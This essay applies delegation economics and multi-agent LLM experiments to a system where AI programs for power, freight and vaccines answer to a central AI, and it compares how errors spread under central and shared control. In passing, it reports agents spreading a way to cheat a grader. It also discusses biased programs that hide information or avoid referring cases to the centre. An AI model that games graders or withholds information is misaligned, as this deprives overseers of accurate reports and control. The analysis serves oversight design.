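A ceiling is the best arrangement of its kind here. Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, credit Bengt Holmström with proving in 1977 that when the truth is uniformly distributed, losses are squared and the bias is constant, the superior should permit a single unbroken range of decisions, which means a ceiling if the bias is upward. Later work extended the result to many other cases, but offering only two options can be better when the bias varies strongly with circumstances.

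The centre should set the ceiling at the average need on the days when the program hits it. The program hits a ceiling of *c* whenever θ is above *c* − *b*, and the average need on those days is (*c* − *b* + 1)/2. Setting this equal to *c* gives *c* = 1 − *b* and a loss of *b*² − 4*b*³/3. A more biased program therefore gets less freedom. At a bias of 1/2, the ceiling is 0.5 and the program always orders that amount, whatever it knows.

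All this assumes that the program already knows θ. Ball and Gao studied a subordinate that has to work to find out, and found that the superior may want to leave a gap in the permitted range. A vaccine program that hasn't checked the port's stock would order 0.7, the amount it prefers on average. If the centre forbids orders between 0.65 and 0.75, guessing becomes less attractive, so the program has more reason to check. The drawback is that when the port needs 0.52, the program would like to order 0.72 but has to order 0.75, which is worse for the centre as well. The centre accepts this because the gap makes the program check more often.

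Ball and Gao also proved that, for a range of search costs, a superior is better off with a slightly biased subordinate than with an unbiased one. An unbiased program that hasn't checked would order 0.5, which is also the centre's best guess, so forbidding that order is worse for both, whereas forbidding 0.7 is worse mainly for the biased program. This is a reason not to put much effort into removing the last traces of bias from a program that has to gather its own information, but it doesn't apply to one that receives its readings automatically.

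### Formal and real authority

A centre may have the right to decide and still have little influence on what happens. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority". In its model, real authority goes to whoever has the information. A subordinate looks for a good project and proposes it. The superior overrules the proposal if they have found a better project. If they have found nothing, they approve it, because the proposal is probably better than doing nothing and choosing another project blindly could be much worse.

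The superior can get better information by looking into each case, but this discourages the subordinate, who gains less from a search that the superior may override. Suppose the centre finds its best delivery plan, worth 1, with probability *E*. When it finds nothing, it approves whatever the vaccine program proposes, and the program's favourite plan is worth 0.6 to the centre. Suppose also that the program finds that plan with probability 1 − *E*, because it searches less as the centre interferes more. The centre's expected gain, before the cost of its own search, is

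*E* + 0.6(1 − *E*)².

The centre gets 0.60 if it never looks, but only 0.584 if it looks and succeeds in a fifth of cases. It gets more than 0.60 only if it succeeds in more than a third of cases, so looking occasionally can be worse than never looking. Whether an AI program would search less because the centre might overrule it depends on how its developers reward it. A program that gets credit for every good proposal, including those the centre overrules, has no reason to search less.

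Aghion and Tirole list several things that shift real authority downward without changing formal authority, including overload, urgency and having several superiors. More computing power at the centre would shift it back up. If the centre can study every delivery plan, it will overrule more of them, and the programs will lose real authority even though the rules about who decides what stay the same.

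Aghion and Tirole's model favours delegating decisions that matter little to the superior, or on which the superior can trust the subordinate. They note that companies often leave manufacturing, purchasing and short-term investment to their divisions, while headquarters keeps advertising and bargaining with unions, which affect the rest of the firm. A superior should also keep decisions it already understands very well. By this standard, the freight program should choose its own lorries and repair schedules, and the centre should rank hospitals against factories. As a middle course, the program can act without approval and the centre can reverse the action later. Reversal has its own drawbacks, so the centre intervenes only when leaving the mistake in place would be worse.

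Formal authority also affects what information reaches the centre. When a subordinate's interests differ widely from its superior's, and the superior can overrule it, the subordinate does better to hide what it knows, because the information would help the superior overrule it. An independent subordinate lacks this reason to hide information, so the centre may learn more about the world's cold stores from a vaccine program that it cannot overrule.

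### Decisions that have to fit together

The freight program decides when ships arrive at a port, and the grid program decides when the port gets extra power for refrigerated containers. Each has a time that suits its own work best, but if the times differ, the containers warm up. The two decisions therefore need to be coordinated, but *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) found that coordination often doesn't require central control.

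Their model has two divisions. Division 1 has an ideal decision θ₁ that only its manager knows, and if the divisions choose *d*₁ and *d*₂, its loss is

(*d*₁ − θ₁)² + δ(*d*₁ − *d*₂)².

Division 2's loss has the same form. The number δ measures how much it matters that the decisions match. Each manager puts weight λ on their own division's loss and 1 − λ on the other's, so λ = 1/2 means no bias and λ = 1 means complete selfishness. The managers either exchange reports and then decide separately, or report to an unbiased headquarters that makes both decisions.

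Headquarters always gets better reports than the managers give each other, because its aims are closer to each manager's than the other manager's are. But as matching becomes more important, the reports to headquarters get worse, because each manager expects a compromise and exaggerates to pull it their way. Reports between managers get better, because each has more to lose from ignoring the other. The table below, calculated from the paper's formulas, shows the loss beyond what a fully informed headquarters would have, as a percentage of the total variance of θ₁ and θ₂.

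| Weight on own division (λ) | Importance of matching (δ) | Headquarters decides | Divisions decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 5.4 | 7.8 |

Central control works better only when the managers are quite selfish and matching is important. If λ is between 1/2 and 17/28 (about 0.61), letting the divisions decide works better however important matching is, although the difference can be tiny. Alonso and colleagues give the example of General Motors, whose president, Alfred Sloan, set up a committee in the 1920s where engineers from different divisions exchanged ideas while the division managers kept their authority.

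Freight and grid programs could therefore settle arrival times between themselves if each gives some weight to the other's results. If each gives weight almost only to its own results, the centre should set the times for both. The model has one round of messages and, in its main version, two divisions of equal size, so it is of little use for a port where 50 programs have to agree.

It also assumes that headquarters cannot commit in advance to how it will use the reports. Alonso and colleagues note that in models where a superior can commit, centralisation is never worse than delegation. A centre that could commit could promise to order whatever the vaccine program would have ordered, up to 0.8, and get the same result as delegating. Human bosses find such promises hard to keep. An AI centre might find it easier if its designers fixed its decision rule in code that the programs could inspect.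 The case for real delegation would then rest more on speed, limited communication and the danger that somebody changes the code.

Sharing control can also improve the reports about decisions that the centre keeps. Alonso (2009), in *Strategic control and strategic communication*, found that when a superior has two related activities, letting a subordinate control one can make its reports on the other more informative. This works when the activities are complements, so that more of one makes the other more valuable. For example, the centre might decide how many cold stores to build and let the vaccine program decide how many doses to send through them. If the activities are substitutes, such as cold stores and refrigerated lorries that could each do the job, sharing control makes the reports worse and is never worthwhile.

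### Passing hard cases upward

Programs and the centre may also divide their work by difficulty. In 2000 the economist Luis Garicano analysed firms as knowledge hierarchies, in which workers handle common problems and pass the ones they cannot solve to specialists above them. This leaves the specialists free to work on the harder problems.

A simplified version shows how much to pass upward. Rank the problems at a port from the most to the least common, and suppose that a program with *z* units of training can solve all but a share e^(−*z*) of them. If a unit of training costs *c* and passing up every problem would cost *h*, the total cost is

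*cz* + *h*e^(−*z*).

This is lowest when e^(−*z*) = *c*/*h*, so the program should pass a share *c*/*h* of its problems up to the centre. If *c* is 1 and *h* is 20, that is 5 per cent, or 500 out of 10,000 cases a day. Halving the cost of help, *h*, raises the share to 10 per cent, so the centre decides more, while halving the cost of training, *c*, lowers it to 2.5 per cent, so the program decides more.

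AI makes both cheaper, but it probably lowers the cost of training more, because programs can be copied. Developers can train one freight program and install it at a thousand ports, which divides the training cost per port by a thousand. A program would then rarely need to pass a case upward for lack of knowledge, unless the case was new to every copy. The better reasons would be that the decision affects other programs or that the program's bias matters.

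The calculation also assumes that a program recognises which problems it cannot solve and has no reason to hide them. An overconfident freight program would reroute a ship through a closing strait without consulting the centre. A biased one might avoid referring cases where it expects the centre to disagree. The centre can guard against both by specifying in advance some cases that the program must always refer, such as any plan that leaves an island without vaccine.

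Put together, these results suggest the following division for the grid, freight and vaccine system:

| Decision | Why | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a local grid | Local readings, little time and little conflict of interest | The grid program |
| Lorries for one port | Good local knowledge and a moderate bias | The vaccine program, up to a ceiling |
| Arrival times and extra power | Each program knows half of what matters | The two programs, or the centre if they are very biased |
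| Closing a port for a week | A yes-or-no choice with enough time to ask | The centre, on the freight program's advice |
| An unfamiliar fault in a cold store | No copy of the program has met it before | The centre or a specialist program |
| Hospitals before factories | Large conflict of interest and little need for local detail | The centre |

### Where programs differ from managers

AI programs should be easier to manage than people in one respect, because developers choose a program's reward directly and can retrain it. Alonso and colleagues remark that if a firm could choose its managers' bias by contract, it would set λ to 1/2, and then it wouldn't matter who decided. Firms can't easily do this, partly because managers work harder for results they are personally responsible for. In *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, Xian, Gabison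 and colleagues (2025) compare companies with systems of language-model agents. They also trace the agents' incentives to a reward function, whereas a company relies on contracts and on balancing risk against reward. They warn that standard theories of organisation don't account for agents that behave inconsistently in their roles over a long exchange, or for the difficulty of evaluating agents properly.

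That difficulty matters because the lorry model assumes the centre knows the bias. Suppose instead that the program's bias is either 0 or 0.4, with equal probability, which still averages 0.2. Full delegation now has an expected loss of 0.080, twice as much as before and hardly better than an uninformed centre. The best ceiling is 1 minus the square root of the average squared bias, or about 0.72 instead of 0.8, and the loss under it is about 0.044. Uncertainty about the bias is therefore a reason to allow less freedom, even if the average is unchanged. It can also overturn Dessein's result. Rush, Smirnov and Wait (2010) found in *Communication Breakdown* that a superior unsure of an expert's motives may do better to ask for advice than to delegate.

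An update could change a program's aims overnight, whereas a human manager's usually change slowly. If the bias rose from 0.2 to 0.4 and the centre left the ceiling at 0.8, the expected loss would rise from 0.029 to 0.088, which is slightly worse than ignoring the program but better than the 0.160 expected without a ceiling. With the ceiling in place, even a program that always ordered as much as it could would cause a loss of only 0.173. A centre that cannot measure bias reliably should therefore reset the ceiling to a cautious level after every update and raise it as evidence accumulates.

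Bias may also grow with capability. Xian and colleagues state that using a more capable underlying model raises the chance of misaligned behaviour, though they cite other work for this and did not test it. If they are right, a more capable program should perhaps have less freedom. Suppose an older vaccine program estimates θ with an average squared error of 0.03 and has a bias of 0.1. Its loss under full delegation is 0.03 + 0.1² = 0.04. A newer program with an average squared error of 0.01 and a bias of 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.2² = 0.05. A centre that judged the two by their forecasts would give more freedom to the newer program, even though delegating to it leads to a greater loss.

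Finally, squared loss describes disasters poorly. Let θ now be the right load for a power line, and suppose the line burns out if the load is more than 0.15 above θ. If the four arrangements make the same choices as before, a grid program with a bias of 0.2 and full freedom burns out the line every time. With a ceiling of 0.8, it burns out the line 65 per cent of the time. An uninformed centre does so 35 per cent of the time, and a centre that asks first does so 30 per cent of the time. Both forms of delegation are now worse than both forms of central control. The centre could prevent burnouts by always choosing a load of 0.15, but its ordinary squared loss would then be 0.206. A limit tied to the line's temperature would be much better than a fixed ceiling, because it would tighten when the safe load was low.

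Some emergencies may still be better left to the programs. Deimen and Szalay modelled a decision-maker who loses something by departing from the usual plan and therefore reacts less strongly than the expert advising them would like. The further conditions are from normal, the more the two disagree, the more the expert exaggerates, and the less the decision-maker learns. Delegation becomes relatively more attractive when extreme conditions are made more likely with the overall variance unchanged. Their examples include officials who delayed evacuating Germany's Ahr valley despite flood warnings, and managers who launched the space shuttle *Challenger* although engineers had warned about the cold. Losses in their model are still squared, so it cannot settle what to do about the power line. But it does identify the opposite danger to a reckless program, which is that the centre may delay acting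 on a warning because it would lose something by changing the plan.

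## What have experiments with teams of AI agents found?

Researchers can test some of these trade-offs on teams of language-model agents by giving the same models the same work under different divisions of authority. At first they mostly catalogued failures. In 2025 Mert Cemri and colleagues listed 14 ways such teams go wrong, grouped into poor specifications, agents working at cross purposes, and missing or faulty checks. Researchers need a controlled comparison, not just a list of failures, to tell whether a single agent would have done better.

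Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran one at Google and MIT and later extended it. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in five arrangements:

- a single agent that does everything;
- an independent team, whose agents work without contact while a last step joins their outputs without comparing them;
- a centralised team, in which an orchestrator splits the task, assigns the parts, checks the results and combines them;
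- a decentralised team, whose agents debate in rounds until they agree;
- a hybrid team, which has an orchestrator but also lets the agents exchange some messages directly.

The experiment used six benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. All nine models were tested on four benchmarks, but only eight on the other two because Anthropic had withdrawn one model, which makes 4 × 9 × 5 + 2 × 8 × 5 = 260 configurations. Every arrangement had the same prompts, the same tools and the same total budget for reasoning, on average 4,800 tokens (pieces of text a little shorter than a word) per task. The agents in a team therefore had to share the budget that a single agent had to itself.

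| Task | Single agent's success rate | Independent team | Centralised team | Decentralised team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| Crafting in a game | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

The changes are relative, so the 80.8 per cent gain in financial analysis was a rise in the success rate from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent. On the sixth benchmark, which consists of command-line tasks, independent teams gained 1.7 per cent and centralised teams lost 19.2 per cent. The average change across all benchmarks and team types was −0.3 per cent. Small differences on the software repair and command-line benchmarks are unreliable, because each configuration had only 20 tasks and an uncertainty of about 20 percentage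 points.

Records of the agents' work explain the two extremes. To build a wall in the crafting game, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone and crafted the wall in three turns. A centralised team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third, although only the third had anything useful to do. In financial analysis, one agent could read regulatory news while a second read company filings and a third studied the effects on operations. The difference depends on whether each step has to wait for the one before. Complexity doesn't explain it, because Kim and colleagues scored both benchmarks as almost equally complex (0.41 and 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1). Checking the cold stores at 40 ports would resemble the financial task, and restarting a power grid after a blackout would be more like the crafting.

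### The errors a centre catches

Kim and colleagues also reported an error amplification of 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised ones, with a single agent counting as 1. This number estimates how much extra work a team's coordination failures cause, based on the text that the agents produce along the way. It doesn't mean that independent teams failed 17 times as often, which would be impossible because single agents already failed more than half the time. Kim and colleagues separately put the ratio of a team's failure rate to a single agent's at only about 1.1 to 1.3. The table below shows this ratio, calculated from their average success rates.

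| | Single agent | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 46.6% | 37.0% | 47.7% | 46.3% | 45.2% |
| Failures relative to a single agent | 1 | 1.18 | 0.98 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Error amplification (extra work) | 1 | 17.2 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| Turns per task | 7.2 | 11.4 | 26.1 | 27.7 | 44.3 |

The extra-work figure was also a weak predictor of success on its own once the analysis accounted for the other measures. The results for factual errors were clearer. Independent teams made 4.6 per cent more errors than single agents, while the three kinds of team that checked their agents' work made 22.7 per cent fewer on average. Decentralised teams were among these three, so the benefit seems to come from checking, whether by an orchestrator or a fellow agent.

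The hybrid team is the closest of the five to the grid, freight and vaccine system, where programs answer to a centre and also deal directly with each other. It succeeded more often than the independent team but slightly less often than the centralised and decentralised ones, and it needed the most turns. Coordination failures, such as misread messages or two agents claiming the same job, came to 12.4 per cent in hybrid teams, compared with 1.8 per cent in centralised and 3.2 per cent in decentralised ones. With so small a budget, a second channel of communication may use up more of it than the benefits justify.

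In a further test on web research, Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models in one team. In all three model families, centralised teams did better with strong workers under a weak orchestrator than with weak workers under a strong one. This fits Drexler's view that a coordinator needs only a fraction of what the specialists know, but the result comes from a single benchmark.

### The 45 per cent threshold

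According to Kim and colleagues, a team brings little or no gain once a single agent succeeds at more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. There are then fewer failures to correct, but coordination still uses as much of the budget. They fitted a statistical model to all 260 configurations and set the threshold where the predicted effect of adding agents turns negative. The rule was right in about 15 of 16 cases on the two benchmarks they added later.

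The exact threshold is uncertain. It comes from dividing one coefficient, 0.040, by another, 0.236, and the first has a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155, so it may well be zero. Kim and colleagues call the threshold their most robust finding, but the coefficient that passed their strictest tests shows only that teams succeed more often on tasks where single agents also succeed more often, as one would expect. The evidence that teams help less on such tasks was only suggestive under those tests.

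Newer experiments have found large gains well above the threshold. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (Mao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on long programming tasks, comparing a single agent, a main agent that could hand work to subagents, and a team without an orchestrator.

| Tasks and model | Single agent | Main agent with subagents | Two agents, no orchestrator | Four agents, no orchestrator |
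|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command line, GPT-6 Astra | 71.7% | 71.7% | 85.0% | 81.7% |
| Command line, Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.7% | 80.0% | 93.3% | 89.2% |
| Software, GPT-6 Astra | 88.3% | 90.0% | 98.3% | 90.0% |
| Software, Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.7% | 50.0% | 88.3% | 90.8% |

The teams usually cost more in total. On the command-line tasks with GPT-6 Astra, two agents cost $13.65 per task and a single agent $9.01. But with Claude Opus 5.5, two agents cost $17.91 against $20.31 for one, and took half the time. On an older software benchmark with a smaller model, two agents solved 63.7 per cent at $0.24 per task, while the best single agent solved 54.7 per cent at $0.26. Extra spending can't explain the results where the teams cost less. The threshold may therefore reflect tiny budgets and rounds of debate more than teams in general.

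The evidence is limited because each of the two main benchmarks had only ten tasks, so a single task changes the score by ten percentage points, and results varied considerably between the three runs. Mao and colleagues also picked tasks on which a single agent was slow, because on short tasks one agent often finishes before coordination can help.

### Working without an orchestrator

The orchestrator's main drawback in these tests was delay. In one task, building a simulated games console, Claude's main agent spent 73 per cent of its time waiting for subagents. The subagents could not see each other's work, so some repeated the same investigation. In the software tasks, the main agent often delayed submitting the finished program while it waited, and a ten-minute limit on idle time then ended the run with nothing submitted. That limit is a setting in one product, so the fall from 71.7 to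 50.0 per cent exaggerates the general disadvantage of a central controller.

Mao and colleagues replaced the orchestrator with a shared log and a queue of tasks. An agent claims a task from the queue, works on it, and adds short entries to the log as soon as it has something useful to report, including failed approaches. Other agents can copy the attached files straight away. Agents may not edit old entries, so an agent that finds a mistake adds a new entry describing it. In one task, two agents started adjusting the same parts of an optical device. One saw the other's claim in the log, stopped its search and went back to a different part of the design. On the games console, four agents working this way spent 2 per cent of their time waiting and finished 5.5 times faster than Claude with subagents.

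Removing any one feature, such as the display of who is working on what, made two agents about as slow as one. Accuracy fell by at most 3.3 points, so most of the accuracy gain remained, and its source is less clear than that of the speed gain. Four agents were less accurate than two in three of the four comparisons. Each agent submits a complete solution, so a single faulty part can spoil more submissions when agents reuse more of each other's work.

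These teams still had some central authority. The software lets only one agent claim each task, keeps the log and tracks which agents are still running, and the first agent to start proposes how to divide the work. Somebody set these rules in advance, as with the rent and the auctions in the economy of language models. Such rules reduce a centre's workload without requiring it to make any judgements.

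The log works poorly for exact counting. On a benchmark of classifying and counting many entries, the decentralised team scored 53.3 per cent with GPT-5. A centralised method, in which a root process runs code and sends out smaller questions, scored 56.0 per cent. Mao and colleagues combined the two and scored 64.0 per cent, at a lower cost than either method alone. The combination also scored highest on questions about long documents, with 60.3 per cent against 57.9 and 55.8.

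### Between central and decentralised control

That last result favours a mixture, but it comes from testing only one. In *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination*, Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to cover the whole range from centralised to decentralised control. They ran one team of five agents in two modes. In the centralised mode, a controller plans the work, chooses an agent for each step and reviews the result. In the decentralised mode, whichever agent has a task decides whether to do it, split it or pass it on.

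A setting *d*, from 0 to 1, controls how much authority the agents get. The whole task goes to the centralised mode when *d* is 0 and to the decentralised mode when *d* is 1. For values in between, a coordinator splits the task into parts and randomly assigns each part to one of the two modes.

The scale has a break at 0.5. Up to 0.5, the parts are very small and the decentralised mode gets a share of 2*d*, which reaches every part at 0.5. Just above 0.5, the parts are larger and the share starts again near zero, as 2*d* − 1. The table gives the accuracy for reasoning puzzles (the BBH benchmark) and competition mathematics (AIME) at six of the 15 settings.

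| Setting *d* | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9999 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts | Whole task | Small | Small | Larger | Larger | Whole task |
| Share decentralised | 0% | 0.02% | 100% | 20% | 99.98% | 100% |
| Reasoning puzzles | 21.7% | 75.0% | 88.3% | 78.7% | 88.7% | 95.3% |
| Competition mathematics | 61.9% | 60.0% | 58.1% | 66.7% | 58.1% | 48.1% |

Full decentralisation scored highest on the puzzles and lowest in mathematics. An intermediate setting scored best in five of the six cases (five benchmarks, one of them tried with two differently trained teams). Peng and colleagues warn that mixing the two modes may not be the cause, since splitting the task may have helped by itself. The puzzle results support this warning. At a setting of 0.0001, the centralised mode still does practically all the work, yet accuracy rises from 21.7 to 75.0 per cent, which is 72 per cent of the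 gain from full decentralisation.

The other winning settings show the same pattern. On a set of financial puzzles and a set of graduate-level questions, the best setting sent almost nothing to the decentralised mode. On general knowledge, the best setting for one team sent everything there, while the other team did equally well sending half or almost nothing. Mathematics was the only subject in which a real mixture had the highest score outright, at 66.7 per cent. The next-best setting scored 65.9 per cent, using parts of the same size but leaving nearly all of them to the centralised mode. The difference is less than one question out of 90.

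The experiment also tested 13 intermediate values of *d* and only two extremes. If *d* had no effect, an intermediate value would still be expected to do best on about 5.2 of the six benchmarks, so the observed five of six is weak evidence. Chance doesn't explain all the results, because the extremes did much worse on some benchmarks. I think the experiment is a good argument for splitting tasks sensibly, but only a hint about dividing authority.

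Training further complicates the comparison. The team that did so well on the puzzles had trained on 634 others of the same kind. Training on general knowledge questions did not have the same effect on scores for those questions, and the fully decentralised team scored 46 per cent in one run and 82 per cent in the other. Results generally varied more between runs when the parts were larger, with 1.1 to 4.0 times the variance. Peng and colleagues suggest that a larger part leaves more choices to the agent that receives it, so small early differences can lead to different outcomes. Hospitals waiting for vaccine might prefer a program with steadier results, even if its average were slightly lower.

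### Letting a model design the team

In the tests so far, people chose how to organise the agents. In several recent systems, a central controller designs the organisation itself. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared six of these systems with a single model that answers five times and takes a majority vote. The single model usually did as well or better, and the teams often cost about ten times as much. The main exception was very hard mathematics, where teams built on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better.

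Many of the automatic teams involved little collaboration or specialisation. In one system, agents running on GPT-5 agreed immediately in more than 90 per cent of cases, and giving them all the role of "assistant" worked slightly better than giving them specialist roles. In another system, which searches for the best workflow, half of the 14 final designs ran the same question through the model three times and combined the answers. Assigning a role evidently adds very little by itself, so a specialised program also needs its own information, tools or training.

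Jwalapuram and colleagues then wrote a puzzle that should suit a team, because each investor's profits can be calculated separately. The solver gets 30 days of share prices and a list of purchases and sales, and must work out which investor reached a target profit first or last. A single GPT-5 with voting got 57.0 per cent right. The best automatic team scored 6.0 points higher at nearly twice the cost, while a team designed by experts reached 96.5 per cent at about the same cost as the single model.

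In the experts' design, one agent turns the question into a standard form. For each investor, a second agent finds the prices and a third does the calculation. The central controller is ordinary program code that sends out the work and picks the winner. It doesn't have to interpret anything, so it can't lose track or misread a report. The code also does some of the reasoning that the single model had to do in words, so teamwork probably doesn't account for the whole gain. GPT-4o, an older model, did not benefit even from this design, because it kept making mistakes in the individual steps.

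Peng and colleagues' financial puzzles were an easier version of the same test, with two investors. Their smaller model got 24.3 per cent right under central control, 41.1 per cent when the coordinator split the task first, and 4.2 per cent under full decentralisation. Dividing the work correctly at the start seems to matter a great deal for this kind of problem.

### Teams of up to a thousand agents

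By late 2026, much larger teams of agents were in use, mostly in mathematics. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) describes two papers that Google DeepMind posted on 2 December. The first proves one case of a set of predictions from the 1980s about class groups, which measure how badly unique factorisation fails in a system of numbers. Cogentic, a system of agents guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano, found the proofs.

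新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how the Cogentic system divides authority. In each round, a coordinator splits the problem into several lines of attack and assigns them to separate provers. One group of reviewers then examines each draft individually, while another compares all the drafts to look for shared blind spots. Both groups assume that every step is wrong until it is proven correct. If they reject a draft, the system rechecks any sound intermediate results and records them in a permanent ledger, along with dead ends.

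The most unusual rule is that the coordinator may not hold mathematical opinions, so it can't guess the answer or favour an approach. It only assigns resources and looks for neglected areas. This resembles the separation of roles in the Open Agency Model, but it restricts the coordinator more. A coordinator that favoured one idea could assign every prover to the same wrong approach, and reviewers would discover the mistake only after the work was done. The rule is hard to enforce, because deciding which approach gets more provers is already a kind of opinion. We also can't tell from one success how much the rule contributed.

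People still chose the goals. Cogentic first proved that the average in question has an upper limit, and the researchers then asked it to find the exact value, which is 2. Pagano later understood the method well enough to generalise it, and gave the general version back to the agents to use on other problems.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes an even larger team at Anthropic, with one lead agent and 999 helpers. The team had to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The lead was instructed to split the problem and assign the parts, and the helpers were instructed to ask the lead if a task was unclear. Beyond that, the agents organised themselves through a shared database, where they claimed tasks, left notes and recorded finished work. They completed the proof in 28.7 hours.

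An earlier team at Anthropic had needed 11 days and a human director to prove the same theorem. Its first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. A platform that mapped every unproved statement solved this problem. The later run used a newer model and started with a list of 59 milestones and 47 results proved in the earlier run, so its faster time is not a fair measure of how it was organised. Martin also mentions that more than half of the runs with 100 agents on a single machine had to stop or restart because they ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.

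All these teams relied on a shared record instead of constant conversation. In a debate where every agent reads every other agent's answer, *n* agents exchange *n*(*n* − 1) messages a round, which is 12 for four agents and 999,000 for a thousand. With a shared record, each agent looks up only what it needs. This supports the earlier suggestion that a centre may be most useful for passing information between programs while they work.

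The mathematical teams had another advantage. Lean, a proof-checking program, decided whether each proof was correct, so neither the lead nor the helpers could get a wrong proof accepted by arguing for it. This makes it easy to follow Tomašev and colleagues' rule of delegating only what someone can check. No such program can certify that a vaccine plan is fair or that closing a port was right.

### From small tests to a global system

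Some of these findings should hold for systems of any size. Agents will waste time if they wait for a busy central controller, and they will repeat each other's work if nobody records it. Splitting a task won't help much when every step depends on the one before. These problems come from how the work is structured, so they would affect freight and grid programs too.

The numerical results may not apply to other kinds of work. The statistical model that Kim and colleagues built picked the best arrangement for 87 per cent of the configurations they had held back, but those came from the same six benchmarks. When they left out a whole benchmark, the model had trouble predicting success rates on it. If the figures don't carry over from office work to web research, they are unlikely to carry over to the world's power supply. The amounts of work also differ. The thousand agents at Anthropic wrote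 about two billion tokens, roughly 400,000 times the 4,800 that a team had for each task in the experiments by Kim and colleagues.

Small tests also often miss rare disasters. Each configuration in that study had between 20 and 100 tasks. If a team gets through 100 tasks without a disaster, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, since a team with that rate would have about a 5 per cent chance of avoiding disaster in all 100 (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At that rate, a freight program that made 10,000 decisions a day would cause 300 disasters daily. Average success is also a poor guide to choosing a team for a power grid, where one that fails slightly more often but never badly would be the better choice.

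The agents in these comparisons also shared a goal and had nothing to gain from misleading each other. In the terms of the delegation models, their bias was close to zero. We therefore can't learn from these experiments whether a vaccine program would order too many lorries, or whether a centre would notice. But in a DeepMind test with a larger team of 100 agents, a way of cheating the grader reportedly spread in 27 minutes (Constantin, 2026, *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*).

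Finally, the researchers fixed the division of authority in advance, and it had to last only until the end of the task. The orchestrator couldn't take over the queue permanently, nor could an agent refuse to give it back. An experiment that tested whether the balance lasts would have to run for months, reward the programs for different things and let the centre change the rules. It could simulate a series of heatwaves, let the centre take over rationing in each one, and count how often the centre gave up that control afterwards.

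## How do errors and bad habits spread through such a system?

Suppose the centre mistakenly tells every port that vaccines keep for ten days without refrigeration instead of five. Every port can act on the error within minutes. If a single freight program makes the same mistake, the error at first reaches only the programs that read its messages, but each of those can pass it on. In a partially decentralised system, errors can spread in both ways.

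In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how errors spread in teams of language-model agents by planting a false claim in one agent and counting how many others came to rely on it. In two teams organised around a supervisor, a claim planted in the supervisor spread to 100 per cent of the team. A claim planted in a worker spread to 9.7 per cent of one team and 15.9 per cent of the other, because the supervisor usually didn't pass it on. In two other teams, where every agent heard from every other, the claim reached nearly every agent within three steps.

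If the same rates held for a centre with ten programs, and each of the eleven were equally likely to start an error, the average infection rate would be about 18 or 24 per cent. The centre is therefore a useful barrier unless it is much more error-prone than the programs. Appointing a reviewer wasn't enough to stop the spread. Six teams, some with reviewers, took part in the main test, and five ended up fully infected. The test was harsh, though, because Xie and colleagues planted the claim in an agent's own instructions, which it had little reason to doubt.

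They also give a rule for when a mistake spreads. Suppose each program reads the work of *k* others. In each round, it picks up a mistake from any one of them with probability β, and a program that has the mistake drops it with probability δ. While the mistake is still rare, the number of programs that have it is multiplied each round by about

1 − δ + β*k*.

The mistake spreads if β*k* is greater than δ. With β = 0.05 and δ = 0.2, it grows by 10 per cent a round if each program reads six others, and shrinks by 5 per cent a round if each reads three. Xie and colleagues estimated δ at between 0 and 0.025 in the teams they studied, so agents hardly ever dropped a mistake once they had it.

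When programs read different numbers of others, the largest eigenvalue of the table of connections replaces *k*. For *n* programs that communicate only through a centre, it equals √*n*. A mistake among a hundred such programs therefore spreads at first about as fast as in a network where each program reads ten others, and far more slowly than in one where each reads all 99 others.

### How many errors a check removes

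Suppose a delivery needs ten programs to do their parts correctly, and each errs 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others. All ten are right with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, so about 40 per cent of deliveries contain at least one error. If a centre checks every part and catches three quarters of the errors, the probability that a part is still wrong is 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125. The share of deliveries with an error falls to 1 − 0.9875¹⁰, or about 12 per cent.

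Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, proved a general bound of this kind. A job divided among *n* programs fails at most *n* times as often as one program fails at its own part. If a centre catches a share *d* of the errors, the limit falls to *n*(1 − *d*). In the example, the limit is 10 without a centre and 2.5 with one, and the actual ratios are 8.0 and 2.4. The proof assumes that the programs err independently, that one surviving error spoils the whole job, and that the centre catches about the same share of errors in every part. Banu adds that the amplification figures from the Google and MIT experiments fit the predicted order but do not measure this ratio.

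The extra failures come from the number of parts, not from dividing them among programs. A single program that did all ten parts, with the same error rate on each, would also fail 40 per cent of the time. The bound is easy to misread because it compares the failure rate for a whole job with the rate for a tenth of one.

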